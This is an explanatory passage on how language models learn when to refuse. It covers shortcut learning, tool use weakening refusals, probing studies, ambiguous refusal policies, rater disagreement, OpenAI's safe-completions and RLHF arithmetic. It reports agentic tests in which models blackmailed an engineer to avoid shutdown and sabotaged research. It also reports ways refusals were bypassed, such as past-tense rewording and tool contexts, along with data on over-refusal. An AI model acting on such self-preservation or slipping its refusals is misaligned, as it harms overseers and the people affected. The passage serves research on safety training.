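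Relying on surface cues also leads a model to answer harmful requests that lack the features it has learned to refuse. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models on 5,000 harmful requests with short refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 3.5% of plainly worded harmful requests from other collections. The rate ranged from 45.5% to 92% across four kinds of disguised request, which are *out-of-distribution*, meaning they differ from the training prompts in a way that affects refusal.

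Adding demonstrations did not reliably fix this. A smaller training set contained 800 harmful requests and 2,500 ordinary ones. The larger set cut the 8-billion-parameter model's failures on plain requests from 7.5% to 3.5%, but the model failed more often than before on three of the four kinds of disguise. A 70-billion-parameter model improved on three kinds and got worse on one. Harmful requests made up 24% of the smaller set and only 14% of the larger one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of quantity. Still, it suggests that more examples of a kind the model already handles are a poor substitute for examples of a new kind.

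Wang and colleagues argue that the models had the knowledge to refuse but failed to use it. They randomly sampled 64 answers to each request from the 8-billion-parameter model and counted a failure only if all 64 were unsafe. By that measure, its average failure rate on the disguised requests fell from 61% to 18%. The model could therefore give a safe answer to most of these requests, even if its most likely answer was unsafe.

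However, this measure makes some improvement inevitable, because it counts a failure only when every answer is unsafe. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering a certain request safely. The chance that 64 independent answers are all unsafe is $0.95^{64}$, or about 4%, so its failure rate would appear to fall from 95% to 4% without any change in the model. The request would also count as a success if the automatic classifier wrongly passed a single unsafe answer as safe. The results show that the models could produce safe answers, but they are weaker evidence that the models had "sufficient" knowledge of safety, since a model may sometimes decline by chance.

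To explain why the knowledge went unused, Wang and colleagues borrow an informal bound from research on moving a classifier from one kind of data to another:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$ are the error rates on familiar and unfamiliar requests, $d$ measures how differently the model represents the two groups internally, and $\lambda$ is an error that no amount of training would remove. More demonstrations of familiar requests reduce $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$, which was already small. The problem was $d$. In plots of the models' internal activity, plainly harmful requests formed their own group, but disguised ones lay among the harmless requests.

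Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the simplicity of the approved answer. If "I'm sorry" is right for every harmful prompt, the model can learn when to say it from whatever feature is easiest to detect, and the loss does not reward it for working out what is wrong with the request. A rule based on such a feature is called a *shortcut*. The plots are consistent with this explanation, but they don't identify any particular shortcut, and a two-dimensional plot of activity in thousands of dimensions can hide differences that a probe would find.

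The most direct evidence that such gaps come from the choice of training examples is that adding examples can close them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that many leading models of the time complied with harmful requests they otherwise refused when the requests were reworded in the past tense. Adding past-tense examples to one model's training closed the gap, though the model also refused more harmless requests.

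### Falling back on the pretraining prior

A pretrained model already has some tendency to comply with or refuse harmful requests. In the response-tuning experiments, models trained on ordinary answers with no added refusals still declined between 13% and 43% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the data. Part of this may come from stray refusals among the ordinary answers, or from replies too muddled to be useful. The rest is a rough measure of the pretrained model's own tendency. For chat requests, that tendency is mostly to comply, so a model that falls back on it will usually help.

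In other settings the prior can lead to stranger behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several developers acted as agents in fictional workplaces, where they could send emails and use other tools. Some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, including models from Claude 4, then Anthropic's newest family. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's diagnosis. The agents acted on their own initiative, with no harmful request to refuse, but the diagnosis is relevant to refusal because it concerns safety training in general and how models behave in situations that training did not cover.

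Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether the behaviour had spread from training on other skills, and whether the safety training had a gap, so that the model reverted to its pretraining prior. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat without tool use, which had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat. Pretraining text includes plenty of science fiction in which a threatened AI turns on its makers. On this account, Claude 4 treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

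In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Anthropic replaced "Claude" in the scenario with randomly chosen names. The model misbehaved considerably more often under the other names, although it did so fairly often as Claude too. The safety training had evidently attached good behaviour partly to the character called Claude, so it had less effect when the model played someone else.

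That result fits the diagnosis that the bad behaviour came from fiction, but does not prove it. It shows only that some of the good behaviour depended on a name, which is a surface cue. A second experiment addresses the diagnosis more directly. Anthropic changed a pretrained model's expectations about fictional AIs by training it on invented stories about well-behaved ones, none written to resemble the tests, and the model later misbehaved less.

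Misbehaviour kept falling as reinforcement learning went on, which is evidence against the rival explanations, since a faulty reward should have made it worse. But Anthropic had picked the training tasks in these runs for their bearing on harmlessness, so the runs provide little evidence about whether training on other skills, such as coding, contributed to the misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues present reversion to the prior as their best hypothesis. The missing data had also been absent from RLHF, so the gap was not specific to demonstrations.

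Experiments on refusal show a similar weakness when models use tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in several settings. In plain chat, the models refused between 73% and almost 100% of the requests. When the models had tools and instructions to carry out the task, refusal rates fell in every model. The rate fell by 15.5 percentage points in Gemma-4-12B and by 84.4 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 94% to 10%.

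The intermediate settings help locate the cause. A system prompt that described the model as an agent but gave it no tools made little difference. Refusals dropped in all eight models once tool descriptions were present, even when the instructions told the model to reply in conversation. The rates are not perfectly comparable, because a language model judged the chat answers, while in the settings with tools the researchers looked for calls to the relevant functions. However, this difference in scoring is unlikely to explain a drop of 84 points.

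Larger and more recent models also have this problem, though often to a lesser degree. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compares models that accept images as well as text, with and without tools. With tools, every model failed to refuse more often on every test set, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The failure rate of Claude Opus 4.6, which was the lowest without tools, rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

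Refusals learned in chat can still carry over to tool use to some extent. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave seven open-weight models a web address and a tool for fetching the page, and asked them either to summarise the page or to use it for something harmful. Depending on the model, they fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the harmless requests and 8% to 90% of the harmful ones, so all the models held back to some extent. In about a third of the cases where a model fetched a page for a harmful purpose, it also wrote a refusal.

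Nawal and colleagues then trained models to refuse in plain text, with no tools in the training data. In the three cases where the model kept using the tool for harmless requests, the training reduced harmful use but did not eliminate it. Each result comes from a single training run. The training refusals concerned the same harmful tasks as the tests, so only the format was new. Still, the model partly applied the intended rule in a setting that no demonstration covered, and otherwise seems to have followed its earlier habits.

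### Recognising harm without refusing

Refusal rates alone cannot show why a model complies with a harmful request outside its training data. The model may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may contain information about the harm that does not lead to a refusal.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied models that had learned to refuse harmful requests and then partly stopped, which can happen after further training on harmless data. In their opening example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank, but began to give a plan after brief training on 1,600 everyday instructions and answers. It still refused when the same amount of training used maths problems instead.

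The full study covered 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Cao and colleagues fitted probes to each original model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions. These probes work only if the fine-tuned model still represents the distinction in the same way, whereas newly fitted probes might have found it in another form.

They probed each model at the last word of the user's request and again at the end of the formatting markers that mark the start of the model's turn, just before it produces the first word of its answer. Harmful compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions, and the table compares these with the other 54. "Separation kept" is the distance between the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests, as a share of that distance in the original model.

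| Median separation kept | Refusal weakened (84 versions) | Refusal held (54 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Just before the answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |

At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the representations of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones. This shift was larger in versions that complied more, and for the requests that a model went on to answer.

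The probes' score was near-perfect partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate even in the original models, and the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the drift before the answer causes the compliance. The study covers only training on harmless data, so it does not directly show what happens when a chat model first receives an unfamiliar kind of request.

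The work on tools comes closer to that case. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the harmfulness of a request remained easy to read from the models' internal activity when tools were present. In chat, the models refused even when this signal was fairly weak, but with tools they complied unless it was much stronger.

These results, together with the earlier finding that probes can detect harm in models without post-training, indicate that models learn to recognise harm and to refuse separately. They learn much of the recognition in pretraining. Fine-tuning teaches most of the connection between recognising harm and refusing, but this connection can be weak in formats the training left out, or weaken later while the recognition remains. A demonstration of refusal may therefore matter more for linking what the model has already learned about fraud to refusal than for teaching it about fraud.

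The separation is only partial, and a weak connection explains only some failures. Weng and colleagues found that some prompts that got past a model's refusals produced only a weak signal of harm, as the plots by Wang and colleagues would suggest, while others produced a clearer signal that did not lead to a refusal. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares five models' refusals in chat with their use of tools. It reports that the internal signal behind refusal was weaker during tool use in four of them. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe actions in four of the five models, mostly by stopping the model from using the tool at all, so something besides the weakened signal must have contributed to the rest.

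Over-refusal can involve the same separation in reverse. Cao and colleagues tested the original chat models on harmless requests written to look harmful. The probe just before the answer flagged between 47% and 83% of these as harmful, while the probe at the end of the request flagged only 1% to 6%. This could mean that the models represented the requests as harmless but leaned towards refusing them anyway. However, the end-of-request probe also missed between 49% and 73% of the harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, so its low rate on the harmless ones may partly reflect a tendency to flag few unfamiliar requests of any kind.

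A model that recognized harm perfectly and reliably refused whenever it did might still not follow its developer's policy. A policy may allow a summary of a fraud case but forbid a template for the same fraud, and a set of training examples can fit more than one interpretation of where that line is.

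## Why examples do not settle where a refusal policy draws its line

Some people pick locks as a hobby and others do it to break into houses, so a developer may want its model to answer some requests about lock-picking and refuse the rest. Suppose an annotator writes four demonstrations, two with helpful answers and two with refusals. At least three rules would produce those four responses. The model could decide by topic, refusing every request about opening a lock without its key. It could decide by intent, refusing whenever the user states a harmful purpose. Or it could decide by level of detail, explaining lock-picking in outline but refusing to give step-by-step instructions.

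| Request | Rule about topic | Rule about stated intent | Rule about detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which padlock should I buy for my shed? (demonstrated) | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| When did people first use padlocks? (demonstrated) | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| I want to burgle the house next door. Take me through picking the lock, step by step. (demonstrated) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| I'm going to steal from a colleague's locker. Give me full instructions for picking the lock. (demonstrated) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
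| I've bought a practice lock and some picks. Take me through opening it, step by step. (new) | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |
| I want to burgle the house next door. Roughly how does lock-picking work? (new) | Refuse | Refuse | Answer |

Each of the three rules is a sensible policy, unlike refusing because of a surface cue, which anyone would recognise as a mistake. A careful person who had only the four demonstrations could not tell which rule the developer intended. If the developer wants the model to answer both new requests, all three rules are wrong, and the policy must be something else, such as refusing only when the user both states a harmful purpose and asks for instructions.

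The number of rules that fit is larger than the table suggests. Each request has three yes-or-no features: whether it is about opening a lock without a key, whether the user states a harmful purpose, and whether the user wants step-by-step instructions. These features can combine in $2^3 = 8$ ways, and the four demonstrations cover only two of them, all "no" and all "yes". A rule assigns "answer" or "refuse" to each of the eight. In general, with $k$ features and $m$ combinations covered, the number of rules that fit the demonstrations is

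$$2^{\,2^k - m}$$

which is $2^6 = 64$ here. With five features and the same two combinations covered, it is $2^{30}$, or more than a billion. A demonstration of a new combination halves the number, and another demonstration of an old one leaves it unchanged.

A model doesn't treat all the rules that fit its demonstrations as equally likely. It has some idea from pretraining of what people usually decline to do, which is why its refusals often extend sensibly to new requests. But that idea comes from many writers who drew the line in different places, and the developer's line may not be the usual one. Researchers have trained models on identical demonstrations, and the models ended up with different values. OpenAI says one reason models depart from its Model Spec is that they can produce the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons" and then behave differently in new situations.

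### Why a policy is harder to infer than a skill

Examples of ordinary skills also fit more than one rule. Any list of correct sums is consistent with addition and with countless other rules that differ from it only on numbers outside the list. This rarely causes trouble, because pretraining text is full of addition and anyone can check a new sum without asking the developer. Nobody can check a new refusal decision that way, because the developer chooses where to draw the line.

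A refusal policy can require different responses to requests that look almost the same. The policy Mu and colleagues used in their experiments allows the model to classify, summarise and sometimes translate harmful material, but not to produce hateful text or criminal advice. The right response therefore depends on what the user wants done with the material, which may be expressed by a single verb in a long prompt. A model that grouped requests by subject would miss this difference, although grouping by subject works well for most purposes.

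Developers also move the line, whereas addition will be the same next year.

### How writers and raters fill gaps in their instructions

The people who produce training data face the same uncertainty as the model. When their instructions don't cover a case, they use their own judgement. In one of the experiments by Mu and colleagues, some annotators ranking answers to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is useless to users outside the United States. A reward model trained on such rankings can't learn from them that the annotators valued a crisis line the user could call, rather than that particular number.

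Another gap in the same project's instructions had larger effects. Mu and colleagues told annotators to collect varied answers to each prompt but did not specify how often the answers to permissible requests should include a refusal for the annotators to mark down. Only about a third of the permissible prompts got one. This caused the imbalance that led the chat model to refuse every permissible request in the test set. The researchers repaired the data by hand, replacing one answer to each permissible prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. They also describe weekly audits of the annotators' work to find gaps in the instructions, and note that fixing a gap may mean discarding data or collecting it again.

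More precise instructions would have prevented both problems, but someone has to notice what the instructions leave out before adding it. Mu and colleagues found the second problem only after they had finished training the model.

### How often raters disagree

If a policy settled every case, raters who knew it would nearly always agree. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

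$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items the raters labelled the same, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, annotators labelled 1,440 answers as safe or unsafe and agreed on 86% of them. Chance would have produced about 50% agreement, so kappa was 0.71. With three classes instead of two, agreement fell to 78% and kappa to 0.60.

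Much of the difficulty comes from answers that are neither a refusal nor full help. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of annotators reached kappas of 0.74 to 0.82 on whether an answer was an explicit refusal, but only 0.49 to 0.61 on a measure that required them to distinguish real assistance from cautious, partial help.

Annotators may disagree because the policy is ambiguous, but also because they misunderstand the task or hold different views about what is harmful. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these three causes. The researchers looked for them in a public collection of 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people. They fitted a simple set of rules to each person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to experts' labels.

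Some annotators marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge only the model's answer. Clearer instructions would fix that. Others marked an answer as unsafe if the model changed the subject instead of refusing, or if it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called such answers safe, but the policy didn't clearly say so, and an annotator could reasonably think that changing the subject leaves a harmful remark unchallenged. Groups of annotators also differed from each other. When a user claimed that the Earth was flat and the model replied kindly and moved on to Mount Everest, millennials were more likely than older annotators to call the answer unsafe. Rewording the policy would not remove that difference, so the developer has to decide whose view to adopt. Oesterling and colleagues point out that the usual majority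 vote treats all three kinds of disagreement alike.

Language models also disagree when they rate answers. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label answers about drugs and weapons, and each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. The dataset came without detailed guidelines, which left much of the standard to the models.

Raters can still disagree when they have the whole policy. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models of the time the complete OpenAI Model Spec and asked whether particular answers complied with it. Each pair of models agreed about 70% of the time, and a version of kappa for more than two raters came to 0.42. The questions were unusually hard because the researchers designed them to set two worthwhile principles against each other. One asked for an exciting story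 about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. The 0.42 is therefore weak evidence about agreement on everyday requests, but a developer most needs a clear policy in hard cases.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the answers of five OpenAI models. All five answers either violated the Model Spec or were too close to call on 1.1% of a random sample of the questions, and on 5.1% of the questions where the models strongly disagreed. If the Model Spec were clear, at least one of five different answers would probably comply, so the researchers treat these cases as a sign of contradictions or ambiguities in the text. OpenAI has revised the document several times since.

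A reader who understands the policy correctly can still need examples to apply it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 test prompts for which a model grades the answers with the full Model Spec in view. The grading became more accurate when a person wrote or checked a short note on what compliance would mean for each prompt, although in theory the Model Spec should have been enough.

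### OpenAI's move from refusals to safe-completions

In August 2025 OpenAI described a change to its rule for when models should refuse. Its earlier models had learned to judge the request, complying fully if the user's purpose seemed harmless and refusing if it seemed harmful. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this works for openly malicious prompts but is brittle for *dual-use* requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. They gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained on the old rule, two requests for the same technical details about a pyrotechnic device. The model fully answered the one with neutral wording but flatly refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, although the information would have been equally dangerous.

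OpenAI's old policy on crime required the model to refuse any prompt that asked for, or closely resembled a request for, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the model judges whether its own answer would make a harmful act materially easier, for instance by giving procedures, solving practical problems or disclosing sensitive data. A user who asks which methods car thieves use most can now get a broad overview of well-known ones. Intent still matters, but only when the user clearly states a wish to do harm, in which case the model should refuse even if the information is general enough to be allowed otherwise.

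OpenAI changed both stages of training to match. The old demonstrations showed a model deciding whether to comply or refuse. The new ones include three kinds of response: a direct answer, a *safe-completion* that gives only general guidance, and a refusal that briefly explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, the old reward had depended on whether the model refused when it should. The new reward is

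$$r = h \times s$$

where $s$ runs from 0 for a severe violation of the content policy to 1 for full adherence, and $h$ runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. An answer can earn a high $h$ directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The following scores are invented, but they show how the formula ranks four answers to the question about car thieves.

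| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| A broad overview of well-known methods | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If the reward were the average of the two scores instead of their product, the full instructions would earn 0.5 and the bare refusal 0.55, so the model would have little reason to prefer the refusal. With the product, a severe violation earns nothing, however helpful it is. But a milder violation with $h = 0.95$ and $s = 0.9$ would earn 0.855 and beat the fully compliant overview, so the formula lets the model trade a little safety for more helpfulness. How much it trades depends on how harshly the safety scorer marks borderline answers.

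To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. They kept the architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and rest of the recipe the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained on safe-completions. All four models answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic four times. A language model graded every answer as safe or unsafe and gave the safe ones a helpfulness score from 1 to 4.

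In the matched pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, with a small decline on malicious prompts about crime. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. The gains were larger between the two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

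The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is partly a result of how helpfulness was scored. The scale defines a score of 1 as an answer with no value, "e.g., hard refusal", so a model trained to give hard refusals gets the lowest score whenever it refuses as its developer intended. The comparison shows that the new model is more helpful to users whose requests it can't fulfil, but it doesn't show that refusal training failed at its aim.

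Human reviewers gave a more independent check. For each of 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, three to five people compared each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They judged safety by their own standards, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which reviewers found each model's answer more helpful, with ties left out of both shares.

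| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Reviewers also gave the lowest safety rating a third less often to the safe-completion version of the matched pair than to the refusal version, and half as often to GPT-5 Thinking as to o3. In a separate test of 620 prompts related to biological risks, the matched pair scored the same on safety, but the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. A grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the same work, attributes the milder failures to the model no longer choosing between complying and refusing, because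 it now stays cautious about details even when it complies.

These results support the new approach as a whole, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the demonstrations and how much from the reward, because the matched models differed in both. OpenAI had also rewritten the policy, and drawing the line in a better place could improve the results under either kind of training. The causes are even harder to separate in the comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, since those models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

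The new rule makes consistent labels harder to collect. Raters agree fairly well on whether an answer is a refusal, but the rule depends on how much help a partial answer gives, and they agree much less about that.

### What happens to old demonstrations

A change like this makes some existing demonstrations wrong, including both refusals and compliant answers. A hard refusal was the approved answer to the question about car thieves under the old policy, but it is an over-refusal under the new one. A complete technical answer to a neutrally worded dual-use request was acceptable before and may now be unsafe compliance. The developer therefore can't correct the set just by removing some of the refusals, and someone has to reconsider every demonstration near the line.

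Mu and colleagues trained a model on safety data that predated their current policy, and it refused too many permissible requests. When they added a reward based on the current rules, it refused fewer. The old data was used for both the demonstrations and the reward model, so the problem affects stored human judgements in general, not only demonstrations.

Refusal policies change often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. The September update adopted safe-completion as the style for refusals. In October, OpenAI extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. In December, it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, including that the model should not take part in violent or sexualised role play with them. The August update gave more guidance on relationships with teenage users and on handling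 false premises in questions. The December change causes particular problems for older demonstrations. One in which the model joins in a violent adventure story may be right for an adult and wrong for a 15-year-old, but the model cannot learn the difference from it if the prompt doesn't reveal the user's age.

OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec for a point up to three months ahead and that training may lag behind. Compliance scores therefore depend partly on when OpenAI trained the model. On Guo and Wolfe's prompts, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, o3 80% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. Guo and Wolfe attribute part of the rise to real improvement, but they expected some increase anyway because the document had changed after OpenAI trained the older models. Some of the GPT-4o answers scored as failures may have been correct when OpenAI trained it.

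Updating demonstrations takes less work than it did when people wrote them all. For its safe-completion demonstrations, OpenAI gave a reasoning model the policy and had it write the answers, then had a second model, also given the policy, filter out unsafe ones. A developer with such a process can change the policy text and generate new answers to the old prompts. But the developer then sets the line in the written policy and uses the demonstrations only to teach it to the model.

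### Whether paired examples would settle the line

A developer could demonstrate the last two rows of the lock-picking table or, more generally, write pairs of similar prompts on opposite sides of the line, so that whatever differs between the prompts must account for the different answers. This helps. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, models whose training included harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones refused far fewer harmless requests than models trained with a much larger set of general prompts. OpenAI applies a similar idea to responses in its Model Spec, where most examples give a compliant and a non-compliant answer to the same difficult prompt. For a request to help plan a tobacco company, the compliant answer starts on the business plan, while the non-compliant one first asks the user to consider the ethics.

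*Safety for Whom?* (2026) applies the idea on a larger scale. The researchers had a model turn each harmful training prompt into two new ones on nearly the same topic, a paraphrase to refuse and a harmless counterpart to answer. Some pairs were clear-cut and others borderline. Training on the harmless counterparts reduced false refusals mainly on new pairs of the same design, built from a separate source of prompts. It helped much less with harmless requests that merely look dangerous, where the improvement came from a different set of examples written for that purpose from a grid of 18 types.

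The lock-picking example shows why. Two prompts that differ in a single feature reveal whether that feature changes the answer while the other features stay as they are. A stated wish to burgle a house may turn an answer about lock-picking into a refusal but make no difference to a question about the history of padlocks. With $k$ features, there are

$$k \times 2^{k-1}$$

such comparisons, which is 12 for three features, 80 for five and 5,120 for ten. If the policy is simple, a developer needs only a few of them. If only stated intent matters, one pair for each feature may be enough for the model to guess the rest. Real policies have exceptions, such as OpenAI's rule that a stated wish to do harm overrides the permission to give general information, and each exception needs examples of its own.

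Pairs also take a lot of work to check. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) deals with requests that combine images and text. Two annotators chose whether a model should allow, warn, review or refuse in each of 27,819 cases. They disagreed on 4,032, and in another 932 they agreed with each other but not with a model's independent assessment, so 18% of the labels went to a further round of judgement. The annotators also checked whether the change of context in 3,070 pairs had the intended effect on the right response, and they disagreed on about one pair in ten.

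Some of that disagreement is unavoidable, because reasonable people differ on examples close to the line. Those examples are also the first to become wrong when the policy changes. A refusal to help burgle the house next door would be correct under all three rules in the table and under most rules a developer might adopt later. The demonstration about the practice lock is far more informative, but it has to be rewritten if the developer switches from judging intent to judging detail.

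## How feedback on a model's own answers changes its behaviour

An annotator writing a demonstration for the practice lock request must know what the policy allows and give the right amount of detail. Comparing two answers the model has already written takes less skill, and it shows the developer how the model responds to the request. RLHF uses many such comparisons to change the model's behaviour.

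### Sampling, comparing and scoring

A chat model picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so a developer who repeats the request for a message from the bank can get different answers. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues had annotators write a prompt and choose the better of two answers. To make the answers differ more, the researchers used two versions of the model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Annotators also rated how much better their chosen answer was, on a four-point scale from negligibly to significantly better.

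A reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that produces one number instead of word probabilities. Let $r(x,y)$ be its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If the annotator preferred $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a predicted probability that an annotator prefers $y_c$. If both answers have the same score, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the prediction is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Touvron and colleagues also subtracted a margin from the difference. The margin was larger for clearer preferences, so the reward model had to put the scores of very unequal answers further apart.

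Only differences between scores affect this loss, so adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves it unchanged. A reward model can therefore learn that one scam message is worse than another without learning how either compares with a refusal.

### What Llama 2's comparisons could teach

Meta's annotators labelled each answer in the safety comparisons as safe or unsafe, which shows how often a pair bore directly on refusal.

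| Answers in the pair | Share of pairs | What the preference can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer safe, other unsafe | 18% | That a safe answer is better than an unsafe one |
| Both safe | 47% | Which safe answer is better, for instance a short refusal or a lecture |
| Both unsafe | 35% | Which unsafe answer is less bad |

Meta left out pairs of answers in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Fewer than a fifth of the remaining pairs paired a safe answer with an unsafe one, and some of those safe answers may have been careful help rather than refusals.

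Comparing two unsafe answers can still indirectly teach a model to refuse. If annotators keep preferring the scam message with fewer usable details, the reward model may learn to give lower scores to answers with more usable detail. It might then score a refusal above both messages, because a refusal has no usable detail. But this requires extrapolating from unsafe answers to refusals, and the annotators may have preferred a message for another reason, such as its spelling.

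The split also suggests that for many prompts, the annotators had no choice between a safe answer and an unsafe one. Across all pairs, 44% of the answers were unsafe. If every answer had independently had a 44% chance of being unsafe, about 49% of the pairs would have been mixed instead of 18%. The pairs that Meta left out explain some of the shortfall, but they could explain all of it only if there were a great many of them. More likely, the model answered some prompts unsafely nearly every time and others safely nearly every time. If so, the prompts on which it most needed correction would have produced the fewest useful comparisons.

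Sampling more answers to each request helps because feedback is then more likely to cover both safe and unsafe answers. If a model complies with a harmful request 80% of the time, a sample of two answers includes both kinds 32% of the time, while a sample of ten includes both 89% of the time.

On held-out safety comparisons, Meta's safety reward model scored the annotator's preferred answer higher 94% of the time when that answer was significantly better, but only 55% of the time when the difference was negligible.

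### Updating the model

In the last step the developer trains the chat model to write answers that score highly. Training on the score alone is risky, because a reward model can be badly wrong about answers unlike those it learned from. The developer therefore adds a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the chat model as it was after SFT. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

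$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $p$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $p_{\text{ref}}$ those of the reference model. Both averages are over answers that the model in training writes itself. The second average is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

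If the model can represent any set of probabilities, the best solution is

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the model has only three possible answers to the request for a bank message, with the made-up rewards below, and that $\beta = 1$.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | New probability |
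|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.80 | −2 | 0.108 | 0.12 |
| Clumsy refusal | 0.15 | 1 | 0.408 | 0.46 |
| Good refusal | 0.05 | 2 | 0.369 | 0.42 |

Compliance falls from 80% to 12%. The clumsy refusal remains slightly more common than the good one, despite its lower reward, because it started out three times as likely. Always giving the good refusal would earn a reward of 2, but the penalty would be $\log(1/0.05)$, or 3.0, for a total of −1.0. The mixture in the table has an average reward of 1.05 and a penalty of 1.17, for a higher total of −0.12. Halving $\beta$ would make larger changes worthwhile and raise the good refusal to 71%.

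A real model has too many possible answers for anyone to calculate this solution directly, so a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) approaches it in small steps. It samples answers, raises the probability of those that score better than expected, and lowers the probability of the others.

### Why demonstrations usually come first

Suppose instead that the good refusal starts with a probability of one in a million and the clumsy refusal with just under 20%. With the same rewards, the best solution gives compliance a probability of 17%, the clumsy refusal 83%, and the good refusal about 11 in a million, which is eleven times its starting probability but still negligible.

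Training would probably not achieve even that. The formula accounts for every possible answer, but the algorithm can reward only the answers it samples, and 10,000 samples would have about a 1% chance of including the good refusal. Weakening the penalty to $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the good refusal's probability under the formula to about 10%, but the model would still have to sample that refusal before training could reward it.

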